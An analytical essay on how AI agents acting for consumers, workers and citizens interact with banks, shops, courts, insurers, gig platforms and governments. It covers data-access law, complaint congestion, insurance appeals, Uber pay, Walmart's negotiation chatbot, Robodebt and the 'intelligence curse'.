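Banks had similar disputes with budgeting and payment apps. Many of the apps originally asked customers for their bank passwords, which worried the banks. In 2015 some large American banks temporarily cut off personal-finance sites such as Mint. German banks' standard terms barred customers from entering their security codes on independent payment services, until the country's competition authority ruled in 2016 that this was illegal.

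A European Union directive that took effect in 2018 limits when banks can shut other firms out of payment accounts. With the customer's consent, a licensed firm can read the account or start a payment without a contract with the bank. The firm must identify itself, and the bank can refuse access only if it has evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent use. The bank must report any refusal to the regulator. If a payment goes wrong, the bank normally refunds the customer first, then recovers the money from the other firm if that firm was at fault. The directive therefore already comes close to applying all three of Pattison and colleagues' principles, and it also covers liability.

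The United Kingdom adopted the same rules. In 2017 its competition regulator also ordered the nine largest banks to build free connections that follow a common standard, so that an app could connect to each of them in the same way. These arrangements are known as open banking.

The United States has moved more slowly. A 2010 law gave people a right to their financial data, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau didn't finish the detailed rule until October 2024. The rule would have barred banks from charging for access. Banks sued, and a year later a federal court stopped the bureau from enforcing the rule while the bureau reconsidered it. Meanwhile, JPMorgan Chase announced it would start charging for access, and in September 2025 it agreed on prices with Plaid, a company that connects many finance apps to banks.

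Fees matter more for agents than for people. If each look at an account cost one cent, an app that checked once a month would pay 12 cents a year, while an agent that checked every hour to prevent overdraft charges would pay about $88.

### Rights to shop through an agent

Open banking rules would let a suitably licensed agent check whether its user can afford a washing machine, but they don't cover searching a shop for one. Whether shops can shut agents out is much less settled.

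EU law comes closest to helping agents get access. Under the Digital Markets Act, the largest platforms, including Amazon's marketplace, must give users, or firms they authorise, free and continuous access to data from the users' own activity. An agent could use this to read someone's past orders, but the right to data doesn't include a right to search the shop or buy anything. European contract law can work against agents. In 2015 the EU's top court ruled that the law on databases didn't stop Ryanair from using its terms of service to restrict a Dutch price-comparison site.

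Competition law may do more to stop companies from shutting agents out. In 2025 the same court considered Google's refusal to let an app for finding electric-car chargers work with Android Auto, its system for car screens. The court held that a dominant company that has opened its platform to outside apps may break the law by refusing one, even if the app can survive without access. The company can still refuse if it has a good reason, such as security. It is unclear whether courts would extend this rule to a shopping site that refuses agents.

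American competition law is less helpful. In a 2004 case about Verizon's telephone network, the Supreme Court confirmed that companies generally have no duty to help their rivals. Pattison and colleagues see a possible legal challenge if a company redesigns its product solely to exclude competitors. They also think the FTC could act against a company that claims to be open while secretly blocking or slowing agents, because that would deceive its customers. But a company could avoid that charge by announcing the block, as Amazon did with Muse.

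A broader American right would need new legislation. California already lets people obtain their data in a form that other software can read, but, like the EU rule, this right doesn't extend to having an agent shop for them. In June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner released the AI AGENT Act, a draft bill on agents' access to platforms.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create schemes like open banking in other industries without another act of parliament, though each scheme needs its own regulations. The competition regulator can also impose rules on the most powerful digital companies. Its first decisions, in October 2025, covered Google's search engine and Apple's and Google's mobile systems, but not shopping sites.

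Agent makers could also get access by making deals with shops, without waiting for a law. Amazon says it wants agents to operate openly and with a shop's agreement. But deals would favour makers that can offer something in return, such as a share of the sale or a promise not to recommend rivals, and these terms could make their agents less loyal to users. Even a large company may not get access, since Meta was already Amazon's business partner when Amazon blocked Muse.

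## What happens when everyone has an agent

If companies let agents in and everyone had one, a complaint that now takes an evening would take a minute. People would send many more complaints, and someone would have to deal with them all. Economists call this kind of overload congestion. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. When an applicant sends fifty tailored letters instead of five, employers have more to read and find it harder to pick the right person.

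Having to spend an evening writing a careful letter put off people who expected to lose or didn't much care, so such a letter suggested that its writer was serious. Once an agent can do that work, the office that receives the letters needs another way to tell who is serious. It may use software to read them, charge a fee or make filing harder, and early users of agents could then lose what they had gained.

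### Complaints about banks

Early users seem to gain. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, ran an AI detector on 1,134,512 complaints about financial firms sent to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau between 2015 and March 2024. The share that was almost certainly AI-written rose from near zero before ChatGPT to 9.8%. Firms offered money or other relief for 49.3% of those complaints and 39.9% of the ones that looked human-written.

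People who use AI may differ from people who don't, so Shin and colleagues also used local differences in internet access and in the languages people speak at home. These differences predict who uses AI but shouldn't otherwise affect a firm's answer, and they didn't affect it before ChatGPT. Using this method, they estimated the effect of AI at 6.9 percentage points. The results also suggested that AI users would otherwise have done worse than average.

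In three experiments, 1,010 people acting as complaint handlers were more willing to pay compensation when ChatGPT had tidied up a complaint's wording without changing the facts.

If better wording helps a complaint succeed, the gain may depend on other people's complaints being worded worse. Suppose a bank grants relief in a fixed 40% of cases, and an AI-written complaint is always 6.9 percentage points more likely to succeed than an unaided one.

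| Share of people using AI | Success rate with AI | Success rate without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.2% | 39.3% |
| 50% | 43.5% | 36.6% |
| 90% | 40.7% | 33.8% |
| 100% | 40.0% | – |

Early users gain about 6 points, late users gain almost nothing, and people who never use AI end up 6 points worse off. But if the bank judges each complaint separately and has no fixed budget, everyone can keep the full gain. Shin and colleagues can't tell which case is closer to the truth, because their data stop when fewer than one complaint in ten was AI-written and don't show how firms adapted.

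### Job applications

Employers have had longer to adapt, at least on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short online jobs. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs there between 2021 and mid-2024. After ChatGPT's release, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. The paper estimates that the number employers seriously considered rose only from about 12 to 17.

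A language model scored how closely each application fitted the job. Before ChatGPT, a well-tailored application (one standard deviation above average) helped a worker as much as cutting their bid by $26. By 2024, it helped only as much as a cut of about $15. Tailoring had also stopped predicting whether the person hired would do the job well. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones took less time to write.

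Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written applications carried no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, which roughly made up for the employers' worse choices. So the main losers were good workers whose ability didn't show in their profiles.

The simulation is an extreme case, since employers still put some value on tailoring in 2024. Cui, Dias and Ye's *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) also found that cover letters on Freelancer.com had become less informative, but found no evidence of a change in wages or in how often workers and employers matched. They warn that the damage could be worse in job markets where employers have fewer other signals or people can apply more freely.

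Falling back on other signals, such as track record, hurts capable beginners. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) models an employer who can see applicants' work history but must judge their other qualities from material they can polish. Qian and Yu assume that skill at polishing is unrelated to skill at the job. As applicants' ability to polish becomes more unequal, the best policy gets closer to hiring on track record alone. Qian and Yu suggest hiring people with strong records without asking for a letter, while keeping a few places for others who can pass a demanding written test.

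In the model, an employer that doesn't care about applicants' time may keep requiring letters that no longer affect whom it hires, and the effort of writing them can cancel out almost all of the job's value to the applicants.

### Courts and ombudsmen

An employer can ignore most applications, but a court has to deal with every case. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. For nearly twenty years, about 11% involved someone without a lawyer. In the 2025 fiscal year, the share was 16.8%, and the number of such cases was 41,490, compared with a long-run average of 23,210. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a similar rise in plaintiffs without lawyers.

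AI probably explains much of this. The increase came mostly in cases with a lot of standard paperwork, such as foreclosures, and hardly at all in complex ones, such as patent disputes. In Shah and Levy's random samples of complaints, the share containing AI-written text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. But everyone got ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no comparison group. Cases brought by lawyers didn't become rarer, which suggests that many of the new plaintiffs would not otherwise have sued.

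Shah and Levy found little sign that the extra cases were weaker. Among cases without a lawyer that ended within six months, judges dismissed 63%, compared with 60% before, and the share that settled rose from about 20% to 23%. The number of settlements more than doubled, from roughly 390 a quarter to over 900. But these plaintiffs had never done well. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites a study in which they lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017. So AI has helped more people get something out of a lawsuit, although a larger number of those it helped paid a $405 filing fee and lost.

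By mid-2025, cases without a lawyer generated 38% more filings, orders and other entries in their first six months than before, and cases with lawyers generated 23% more. Cases haven't become slower, but Shah and Levy warn of an arms race in which both sides write more without settling more disputes. Courts can't easily keep up, because Congress limits the number of federal judges and current guidance forbids judges to draft opinions with AI.

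Ombudsmen, who investigate complaints outside the courts, are also getting busier. Complaints to the European Ombudsman (2026) rose by 54% in 2025, from 2,264 to 3,490. The office thinks this was partly because AI tools suggest the Ombudsman to people who need help with the EU administration. Its inquiries rose by only 19%. In Australia, the financial ombudsman received over 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, 23% more than a year earlier. It told Capital Brief that AI-written complaints sometimes include irrelevant material or legal arguments that don't apply in Australia (*AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system*).

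Some of the rise in complaints may reflect bad service rather than AI. Wood reports in *AFCA complaints hit record high in 2025* that the most common grievance in Australia that year was slow handling of insurance claims.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists 84 surges in demand across 11 jurisdictions that officials or other credible sources had linked to AI. The paper's method can't show how much AI contributed to any of them. Most involved ordinary people using AI to write text and doing the rest themselves, and the strain so far has been moderate. Agents that also find the right form, submit it and follow up on it could produce a much bigger surge.

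### Who loses when an office is full

Suppose an office can decide 1,000 complaints a month. Each month 3,000 people have a grievance, and writing a complaint takes an evening, which each person values at $45.

| Type of complaint | People | Payout | Chance of winning | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and strong | 500 | $500 | 80% | $400 |
| Large and weak | 500 | $500 | 10% | $50 |
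| Small and strong | 1,000 | $50 | 80% | $40 |
| Small and weak | 1,000 | $50 | 10% | $5 |

Without agents, only people with large complaints think filing is worth an evening, so 1,000 file and the office keeps up. With agents, filing takes almost no effort, and all 3,000 people with complaints file.

If the office works through the pile in order, the backlog grows by 2,000 a month. After a year, a new complainant faces a two-year wait. Waits normally put some people off, but they don't deter an agent. The office now decides only about 167 large, strong complaints a month, compared with 500 before. People with serious complaints therefore lose most, especially if they need the money soon, while the firms that owe them money keep it for longer.

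Something like this is happening at the Legal Ombudsman for England and Wales. In the year to March 2026 it received over 14,000 complaints, up 37%, and resolved 8,199, according to Solicitor News' *Legal Ombudsman hit by 37% surge in complaints*. But more cases don't always mean longer waits. Sozialgericht Duisburg, a German social court that hears benefit disputes, blamed AI for a jump in urgent cases in 2025, yet its average case took less time than before, according to its *Pressebericht 2025* (2026).

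The office could instead charge a $45 fee. That would bring the number of people filing back to 1,000, but they would be the same 1,000 who filed before agents existed, because the fee would deter the same people the evening's work did. People with small but strong complaints, who had the most to gain from agents, would stop filing again, while 500 people with weak complaints would still file.

A fee that winners get back works much better. At $60, someone with a small, strong complaint expects to win $40 and lose $12 in fees, so it's still worth filing. Someone with a large, weak complaint expects to win $50 and lose $54, so they don't file. The office now receives all 1,500 strong complaints and no weak ones, which is still 500 more than it can handle. People who can't spare $60 or don't know how strong their case is may not file. Schmitz and colleagues warn that fees and similar obstacles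 mostly deter poorer and less digitally skilled people. Such obstacles are also the quickest response. Australia, for example, has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests.

Finally, software could select the 1,000 complaints a person reads. If it passed 60% of the strong ones and one in fifteen of the weak ones, staff would read 900 strong complaints a month instead of 500, but 600 people who deserved a hearing would be rejected. Those people would mostly be the ones without agents if the software favoured polished writing, or people with unusual problems if it favoured familiar patterns.

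Nobody has to lose if AI lets the same staff decide 3,000 complaints properly. Governments introduced AI tools in 21 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, but nearly always for a single step, such as sorting public comments. Laws often prevent software from making the final decision.

### Health insurance

In American health insurance, insurers use AI to review claims, and patients and doctors use it to appeal denials. According to Healthcare Dive, doctors and hospitals report that denials have increased as insurers have adopted these tools. But Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* points out that human reviewers and older software also made frequent mistakes.

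Very few patients appeal when an insurer denies a claim. On HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual insurance, insurers denied 19% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks in 2024, or about 85 million, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Patients appealed about 263,000 of these denials, or 0.3%, and insurers upheld 66% of those. Patients who lose can often ask for an independent review, but they did so in only about 4% of cases. In a 2023 survey, 40% of people knew they had this right.

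The 85 million figure overstates how much treatment went unpaid. Some of those claims were duplicates or had missing information, and others were paid after the doctor sent a new claim. Lack of medical necessity made up only 5% of the reasons insurers gave.

The gap is more striking in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public insurance for older Americans. In 2024, its insurers refused 4.1 million requests to approve treatment in advance. IntuitionLabs cites KFF figures showing that patients or doctors appealed only 11.5% of those refusals but won at least partly in 80.7% of appeals. The cases nobody appealed are probably weaker on average, but even if appeals in them succeeded only a quarter as often, about 700,000 more refusals would be at least partly reversed.

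Agents could clearly help here, because many people give up on cases they might win. It is less clear whether AI-assisted appeals succeed more often than ordinary ones. Claimable writes and sends an appeal for $50. It has had about 4,000 users, and roughly three in four got their denial reversed, according to a Bloomberg report summarised on the blog Awesome Capital (2026). That success rate is much higher than the 34% for appeals to HealthCare.gov insurers, but slightly lower than the rate in Medicare Advantage. Claimable's users may have had unusually strong cases, and nobody has compared them with similar patients who appealed without AI.

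Some of Claimable's methods wouldn't work if everyone used them. For example, it sometimes sends appeals to executives, politicians and journalists to put pressure on the insurer. This may work for 4,000 patients, but not for four million, because journalists won't read that many letters.

PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* describes Counterforce Health, a non-profit that writes appeals for free and copies in state regulators. One clinic coordinator said that after switching to it, she began getting approvals the same day or the next. Claimable has signed deals with four drugmakers to appeal for patients who were denied treatment. The deals could make help cheaper for those patients, but the best-funded appeals may be for the most profitable drugs.

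### Whether a flood can stop wrongful denials

A flood of appeals could do some good by making wrongful denials expensive. Suppose an insurer saves S each time it wrongly denies a claim. A share a of patients appeal, each appeal costs the insurer c to handle, and a share p of appeals succeed. On average, a wrongful denial earns the insurer

S − a(c + pS)

Suppose a wrongful denial saves an insurer S = $200, each appeal costs it c = $150 to handle, and p = 80% of appeals succeed. If 1% of wrongly denied patients appeal, the insurer keeps an average of about $197 per wrongful denial. If more than about 65% appeal, it loses money on these denials. It then has a reason to decide correctly the first time, which also helps patients who would never have appealed. An insurer whose denials are honest mistakes has the same reason to make fewer of them.

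But the insurer can automate too. If software cuts the cost of handling an appeal to $5, the insurer makes an average of $35 per wrongful denial even if everyone appeals, because a fifth of the appeals fail. Making the insurer pay an extra $100 whenever it loses an appeal would turn that into a loss of $45.

A penalty for losing also works better than high handling costs because it doesn't punish correct denials. If an appeal costs $150 to handle, an insurer may pay a $100 claim it doesn't owe just to avoid the appeal, and other customers will eventually pay for that through higher premiums.

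So far, there is little sign that appeals deter insurers from denying claims. HealthCare.gov insurers denied about the same share of claims in 2024 as in earlier years, although with so few appeals they had little reason to change. A study of about 51,000 independent reviews in New York found that the number of appeals rose and that patients' success rate increased from 38% in 2019 to almost 53% in 2025, Healthcare Dive reports. If appeals were deterring insurers from making their worst denials, the success rate should have fallen. But better appeals could also have raised it, and the study didn't examine the causes.

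A better test would have independent doctors check a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed. If appeals deter insurers from wrongly denying claims, insurers that face more appeals should do so less often. Researchers could offer a free appeal agent to members of randomly chosen insurance plans, then compare first decisions across plans, including decisions about members who never used the agent. If the result were a wasteful race, both sides would send more and longer documents, but first decisions would not improve.

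Success rates on appeal can't settle the question alone. They would fall if insurers stopped making bad denials, but also if agents filed more hopeless appeals or if insurers' software started rejecting good ones.

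## Workers, small firms and citizens who cannot easily leave

A patient with a bad insurer can sometimes switch at the end of the year. An Uber driver with a car loan, a small manufacturer that sells mostly to Walmart and a person living on state benefits have much less choice. There is often no good alternative for an agent to find, and the other side usually sets its terms without negotiating, so an agent's bargaining skill helps them little.

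They also have more to lose than a shopper who misses a bargain because their agent was blocked. If Uber closes a driver's account, the driver loses an income. An agent can still help such people choose the best offer they get, check that they receive what they are owed, and use any legal rights they have.

### How Uber sets drivers' pay

Uber used to charge British passengers by time and distance and keep a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing" in London and began calculating the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers can't see the fare, and Uber forbids them to ask the passenger.

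Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, used data-protection law to get around this, since it lets people demand the records a company holds about them. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, to analyse 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers who volunteered their records. The pay figures below are adjusted for inflation, but costs such as fuel haven't been deducted.

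| | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Average hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Average hourly pay, not counting it | £37.01 | £35.91 |

Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25%, as the company says. But the median rose to 29%, because Uber took a larger share of expensive trips, sometimes over half, and lost money on some others. Of the 114 drivers who worked throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards.

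Dynamic pricing may not be the main cause. Pay fell by 14% if waiting counts as work but by 3% if it doesn't, so most of the loss came from longer waits. Drivers blamed Uber for recruiting too many people. Binns and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of dynamic pricing from those of changes in demand or in the number of drivers. Their volunteers may also have had more problems with Uber than most drivers.

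### Apps that judge offers

In Brazil, an app called GigU, formerly StopClub, reads each ride offer on the driver's screen and works out how well it pays for the time and distance. Drivers can then turn down bad offers more easily, but they gain from this only if a better one arrives soon.

Suppose half of all offers pay $12 and half pay $6, and every trip takes 30 minutes. If an offer arrives after every 10 minutes of waiting, a driver who accepts everything earns an average of $9 every 40 minutes, or $13.50 an hour. A driver who takes only the $12 trips waits 20 minutes on average and earns $14.40 an hour. But if offers take 20 minutes to arrive, the driver who takes only the $12 trips earns $10.29 an hour, while the driver who accepts everything earns $10.80. Declining the $6 trips raises hourly earnings only when offers arrive less than 15 minutes apart.

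A driver who refuses an offer is usually waiting for another one from the same company. Uber can therefore make the app less useful just by recruiting more drivers. Some British drivers also suspected that Uber sent them fewer jobs after they refused one. In the audit by Binns and colleagues, drivers whose pay held up had accepted a slightly larger share of their offers than other drivers, though perhaps only because they got better offers.

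If thousands of drivers used an app to refuse every trip that paid less than the same minimum, Uber might have to raise its lowest offers. That would work much like a strike, but competition law might treat it as price-fixing. *O direito do trabalho em fuga* (2025), an article in the journal of Brazil's competition authority, argues that the law should take drivers' dependence on Uber into account and accept collective bargaining as legitimate.

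GigU has already filed a complaint with that authority, known as CADE, accusing Uber of abusing its economic power. In February 2025, CADE ordered Uber to hand over data on its operations and on the drivers it had banned since 2020, according to WageIndicator's *Uber Ordered to Provide Data on Operations and Driver Bans* (2025). CADE's investigators later closed the complaint, but in July 2026 CADE agreed to have its tribunal review it, according to MLex's *Brazil CADE Tribunal to examine two complaints against Uber* (2026).

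*Uber acusa rival brasileira de capturar dados em massa* (Silva, 2026) reports that Uber has made accusations of its own. The company told CADE in September that GigU reads drivers' screens to collect data in bulk and work out Uber's fare formula, violating trade secrets and passengers' privacy. Uber also says GigU is preparing to launch its own ride service. The privacy complaint deserves an answer, since passengers never agreed to share their trips with GigU. But a new ride service could help drivers more than the calculator does, because it would give them another platform to work for.

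For now, moving to another app may not help workers much. About 2 million Brazilians worked through apps in 2025, and they worked longer hours than other workers for 12% less an hour, according to Agência Brasil's *Brasil tem 2 milhões de pessoas que trabalham por aplicativos* (2026). Fairwork's *Indebtedness and Precariousness* (2025) scored ten platforms in Brazil on minimum standards of fair work. Eight, including Uber, got 0 out of 10, and the other two got 1. Platforms score points only for standards they can be shown to meet, so two with the same score may pay differently.

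Courts can change a platform's terms, which a driver's AI agent can only analyse. In November 2026 a Brazilian labour court suspended a scheme that let drivers keep the whole fare but made them buy a pass to use Uber (Coimbra, 2026, *Justiça suspende programa da Uber que cobra motoristas*). The order covers the whole country, and Uber faces fines of $17,700 a day for each obligation it ignores (The Rio Times, 2026, *Brazil Court Halts Uber's Driver Fee Plan*). An agent could have told each driver how many trips would pay for the pass, but the order also protects drivers who have no agent.

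### Checking and pooling pay records

Drivers and couriers can also use software to check whether a platform pays what it owes. An Uber Eats courier built UberCheats, which compared the distance couriers travelled with the distance Uber reported. Couriers logged about 6,000 trips, of which 17% appeared to be underpaid, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data from algorithm tool created by Uber Eats worker*. Couriers who already suspected a problem were probably more likely to use the tool, so the rate for all trips may be lower.

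Pooled records can reveal what one person's records can't. *FairFare* (2025) describes a tool that American labour organisers used in a campaign over a bill on ride-hailing. Forty-five drivers shared data on 76,625 rides. On average, customers paid $24.71 per ride, drivers received $13.60 plus $2.82 in tips, and the platforms took $7.44, or 30% of what customers paid.

AI agents could make this tedious work much easier. Uber typically answered each British driver's request with 40 to 45 separate files, and Binns and colleagues had to write software to combine them. An agent could send the request, sort the files and, with the driver's permission, add them to a shared collection.

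Such a collection could also help drivers decide when and where to work. Binns and colleagues trained a model to predict a trip's pay from details such as its distance and time of day. A model trained on 2022 data failed completely on trips in 2023, when dynamic pricing arrived. Drivers' own experience had probably lost much of its value too. But a model trained on 2023 data explained about 89% of the variation in pay in 2024. Drivers who pool their data could relearn how pay is set fairly quickly, though they would have to do so again if Uber changed the system.

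They would still depend on Uber for the data. The records for the year before dynamic pricing didn't include usable passenger fares, so nobody could calculate Uber's share for that period.

### Walmart's automated negotiations

Small suppliers face a similar imbalance with large retailers. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, according to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*. Hiring more human buyers to negotiate with these suppliers would have cost Walmart more than it gained.

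A chatbot from the software company Pactum made such negotiations worthwhile. In a pilot with 89 suppliers, described in the same article, the chatbot reached a deal with 64% of them, against a target of 20%, and negotiations took 11 days on average. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. Pactum later said Walmart had negotiated with 2,000 suppliers at once and saved 3% on average, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*.

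It is less clear that suppliers gained. Fox Business reports that about 75% of them preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator, but a supplier can like the process and still make less money. Walmart offered some suppliers a chance to sell more in exchange for a discount. Suppose a supplier makes $10 on every $100 of sales. After a 1.5% price cut, it makes $8.50 on the same goods, so it has to sell about 18% more to earn the same profit. Suppliers who agreed presumably expected to do better than by refusing, but some may have agreed only because they feared losing Walmart's business.

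An agent could help a supplier choose what to give up. On sales of $100,000 a year, a 1% discount costs the supplier $1,000. Letting Walmart pay ten days later means financing about $2,740 more at any given time, which costs $274 a year at 10% interest. A supplier that can borrow at that rate would lose less by offering the delay than the discount. But Walmart's buyers wrote the scenarios behind the chatbot's scripts, so a supplier's agent might not be able to propose anything the buyers hadn't thought of.

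Large buyers also learn from repeated deals. MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* reports that an AI used by the shipping company Maersk got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier. An agent provider serving hundreds of suppliers could learn from their deals in the same way.

Large buyers seem to have adopted this software first. Pactum says more than 50 global enterprises use its products, covering $55 billion of spending. A small firm may get more from an agent in markets where it has a choice. It could use one to compare packaging suppliers and electricity contracts, or to find new customers. A manufacturer that reduced Walmart's share of its sales from 80% to 50% could more easily refuse a bad offer from Walmart.

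### What an agent could have done about Robodebt

Citizens can't usually find another tax office or benefits agency. From about 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, the scheme divided a person's yearly income by 26 and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. If the figures didn't match, it automatically raised a debt.

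Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stopped work and claimed benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no income while on benefits. The robodebt scheme would average her earnings over the whole year, giving A$1,000 for every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000. An expert who advised the royal commission on the scheme explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it was especially unsuitable for students and people with irregular hours.

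The government raised about A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against roughly 433,000 people and pursued 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, according to *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for the royal commission. Information Age says 526,000 people received debt notices. The average debt was about A$4,000, so people had far more reason to complain than the customers charged a $20 fee in the earlier example. Their main difficulty was understanding the calculation and proving it wrong.

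An agent could have done much of this. With the student's payslips, it could have repeated the calculation fortnight by fortnight and filed an appeal the same day. But the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some people would have needed payslips from jobs they had left long before. An agent could have asked old employers and banks for records, but it couldn't have replaced any that no longer existed.

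A right of appeal works like an outside option for someone who can't take their business elsewhere. If the student has an 80% chance of getting a debt of A$4,000 cancelled, appealing is worth A$3,200 to her, minus the cost of the appeal. An agent reduces that cost.

But Robodebt continued even though individuals won numerous tribunal appeals against income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The tribunal generally didn't publish decisions at that level, so an agent couldn't have found them by searching. However, an agent provider with thousands of users could have spotted the pattern and helped lawyers find a test case.

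APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) says Robodebt faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely on the basis of averaging. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts a class action settlement among the scheme's costs. Prime Minister Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's description of Robodebt as "neither fair nor legal". Agents could have saved many people money between the end of 2016 and November 2019, and hundreds of thousands of appeals might have forced the government to stop sooner.

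### If employers and states no longer need people

Workers and citizens have rights partly because employers and governments need them. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI could remove that need. Companies pay people well when their work makes money. Governments build schools and run fair courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. If AI does nearly all work more cheaply than people, companies and governments can get their income from AI and have less reason to invest in people.

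Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year. An employer who values that work at $80,000 still won't pay a person more than $10,000 for it, however well the person's agent negotiates. The employee could look for another job, but if every employer has the same system, nobody will offer more.

Drago and Laine compare this with the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. A government funded by mining doesn't need educated taxpayers. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because it won't run out and could eventually replace soldiers and officials too.

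The argument depends on AI replacing people almost completely. If a job still needs a person for a tenth of the work, and the rest is useless without that tenth, that person may have more bargaining power than before. Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions and high costs could slow this replacement, and that people will want humans in some jobs, such as teaching. But they argue that parents' wish for human teachers won't help much if the government no longer has a reason to fund schools.

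One answer is that democratic governments need votes as well as taxes. Politicians still compete for the support of people who have retired from work. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and remains one of the richest democracies. Drago and Laine cite research that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

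They doubt that many countries can copy Norway, which had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. This reply is convincing for countries with weak institutions, but less so for other long-established democracies, which will start with many of the same advantages. The comparison with pensioners also has limits, since younger voters support pensions partly because they expect to retire, and workers' taxes help pay for them.

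People without a vote may still have some influence if their rulers fear a revolt. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite work that credits the threat of revolt for welfare states like Oman's. They expect this threat to weaken as AI makes opponents easier to watch and armed drones make uprisings easier to defeat.

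Laws can also protect people who have little economic power. Robodebt's victims were mostly people on low incomes, and the government still had to cancel their debts. Drago and Laine reply that institutions slow the pull of economic incentives but rarely resist it forever, because countries compete. In their example, bronze weapons were so scarce that only a small elite could have them. Iron later made it possible to arm whole armies, and power spread more widely. If AI made a country stronger without making its people more useful, governments that spent heavily on their citizens might fall behind. That is a reason to expect pressure on rights, but we can't infer from it how quickly they would erode or whether voters would let them.

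Ownership would give people an income that doesn't depend on a job. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per person, so a 3% payout would give each person about $9,000 a year. A worker with that income could more easily refuse a bad job. Drago and Laine want to give ordinary people control over AI and, in the long run, to align AI systems with individual users, which is close to a user-controlled agent. But they warn that a country that taxed AI companies to pay everyone a basic income might fall behind other countries. A government could also take the income away, so people would still need votes and courts to protect it.

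*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes citizens' assemblies, whose members are ordinary people chosen by lot. An assembly could decide how to share the income from AI even if its members had no jobs, as long as the government had to follow its decisions.

AI could also help people coordinate, but Drago and Laine expect it to replace much of people's work before that help is good enough. If they are right, workers should use agents to organise while employers still need their labour. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money for signs of trouble. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, and a large rise driven by AI would suggest that governments were becoming less dependent on workers. Norway shows that such a change needn't hurt citizens, so it would also make sense to track how well governments treat people who don't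 work.

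## What earlier counterweights achieved

Workers, shoppers and tenants had ways to offset the power of large organisations before AI agents existed. Unions organised workers and got them legal rights, buying groups and energy-switching schemes tried to give people better alternatives, and legal aid gave them the help of a lawyer. Researchers have measured what some of these achieved, and the effects range from very large to none.

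### Unions and inequality

The US government's main household survey didn't include a question about union membership until 1973, when unions were already shrinking. Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021), in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century*, filled the gap with opinion polls, mostly by Gallup. The polls cover about 980,000 households from 1936 onwards.

Throughout that period, union households had incomes 10–20% higher than otherwise similar households, and less educated and non-white workers gained the most. Some of this gap could reflect skills the polls didn't measure, although studies that follow workers into and out of union jobs also find a gap.

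Farber and colleagues then estimated how much unions contributed to changes in the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (all households have the same income) to 1 (one household has all the income). The share of households in unions rose by 12 percentage points between 1936 and 1968, then fell about as much by 2014.

| Method | Share of the fall in inequality, 1936–1968 | Share of the rise, 1968–2014 |
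|---|---|---|
| Counting only union households' own gains | 24% | 10% |
| Comparing the whole country over time | 35% | 21% |
| Comparing states over time | 14–17% | 12–15% |

Comparing the whole country over time also captures effects on nonunion workers, for example when a firm raises wages to keep a union out. But it may also include changes that happened at the same time for other reasons, so Farber and colleagues treat the resulting estimate as an upper limit. By any of these methods, unions explain a substantial part of the change but well under half.

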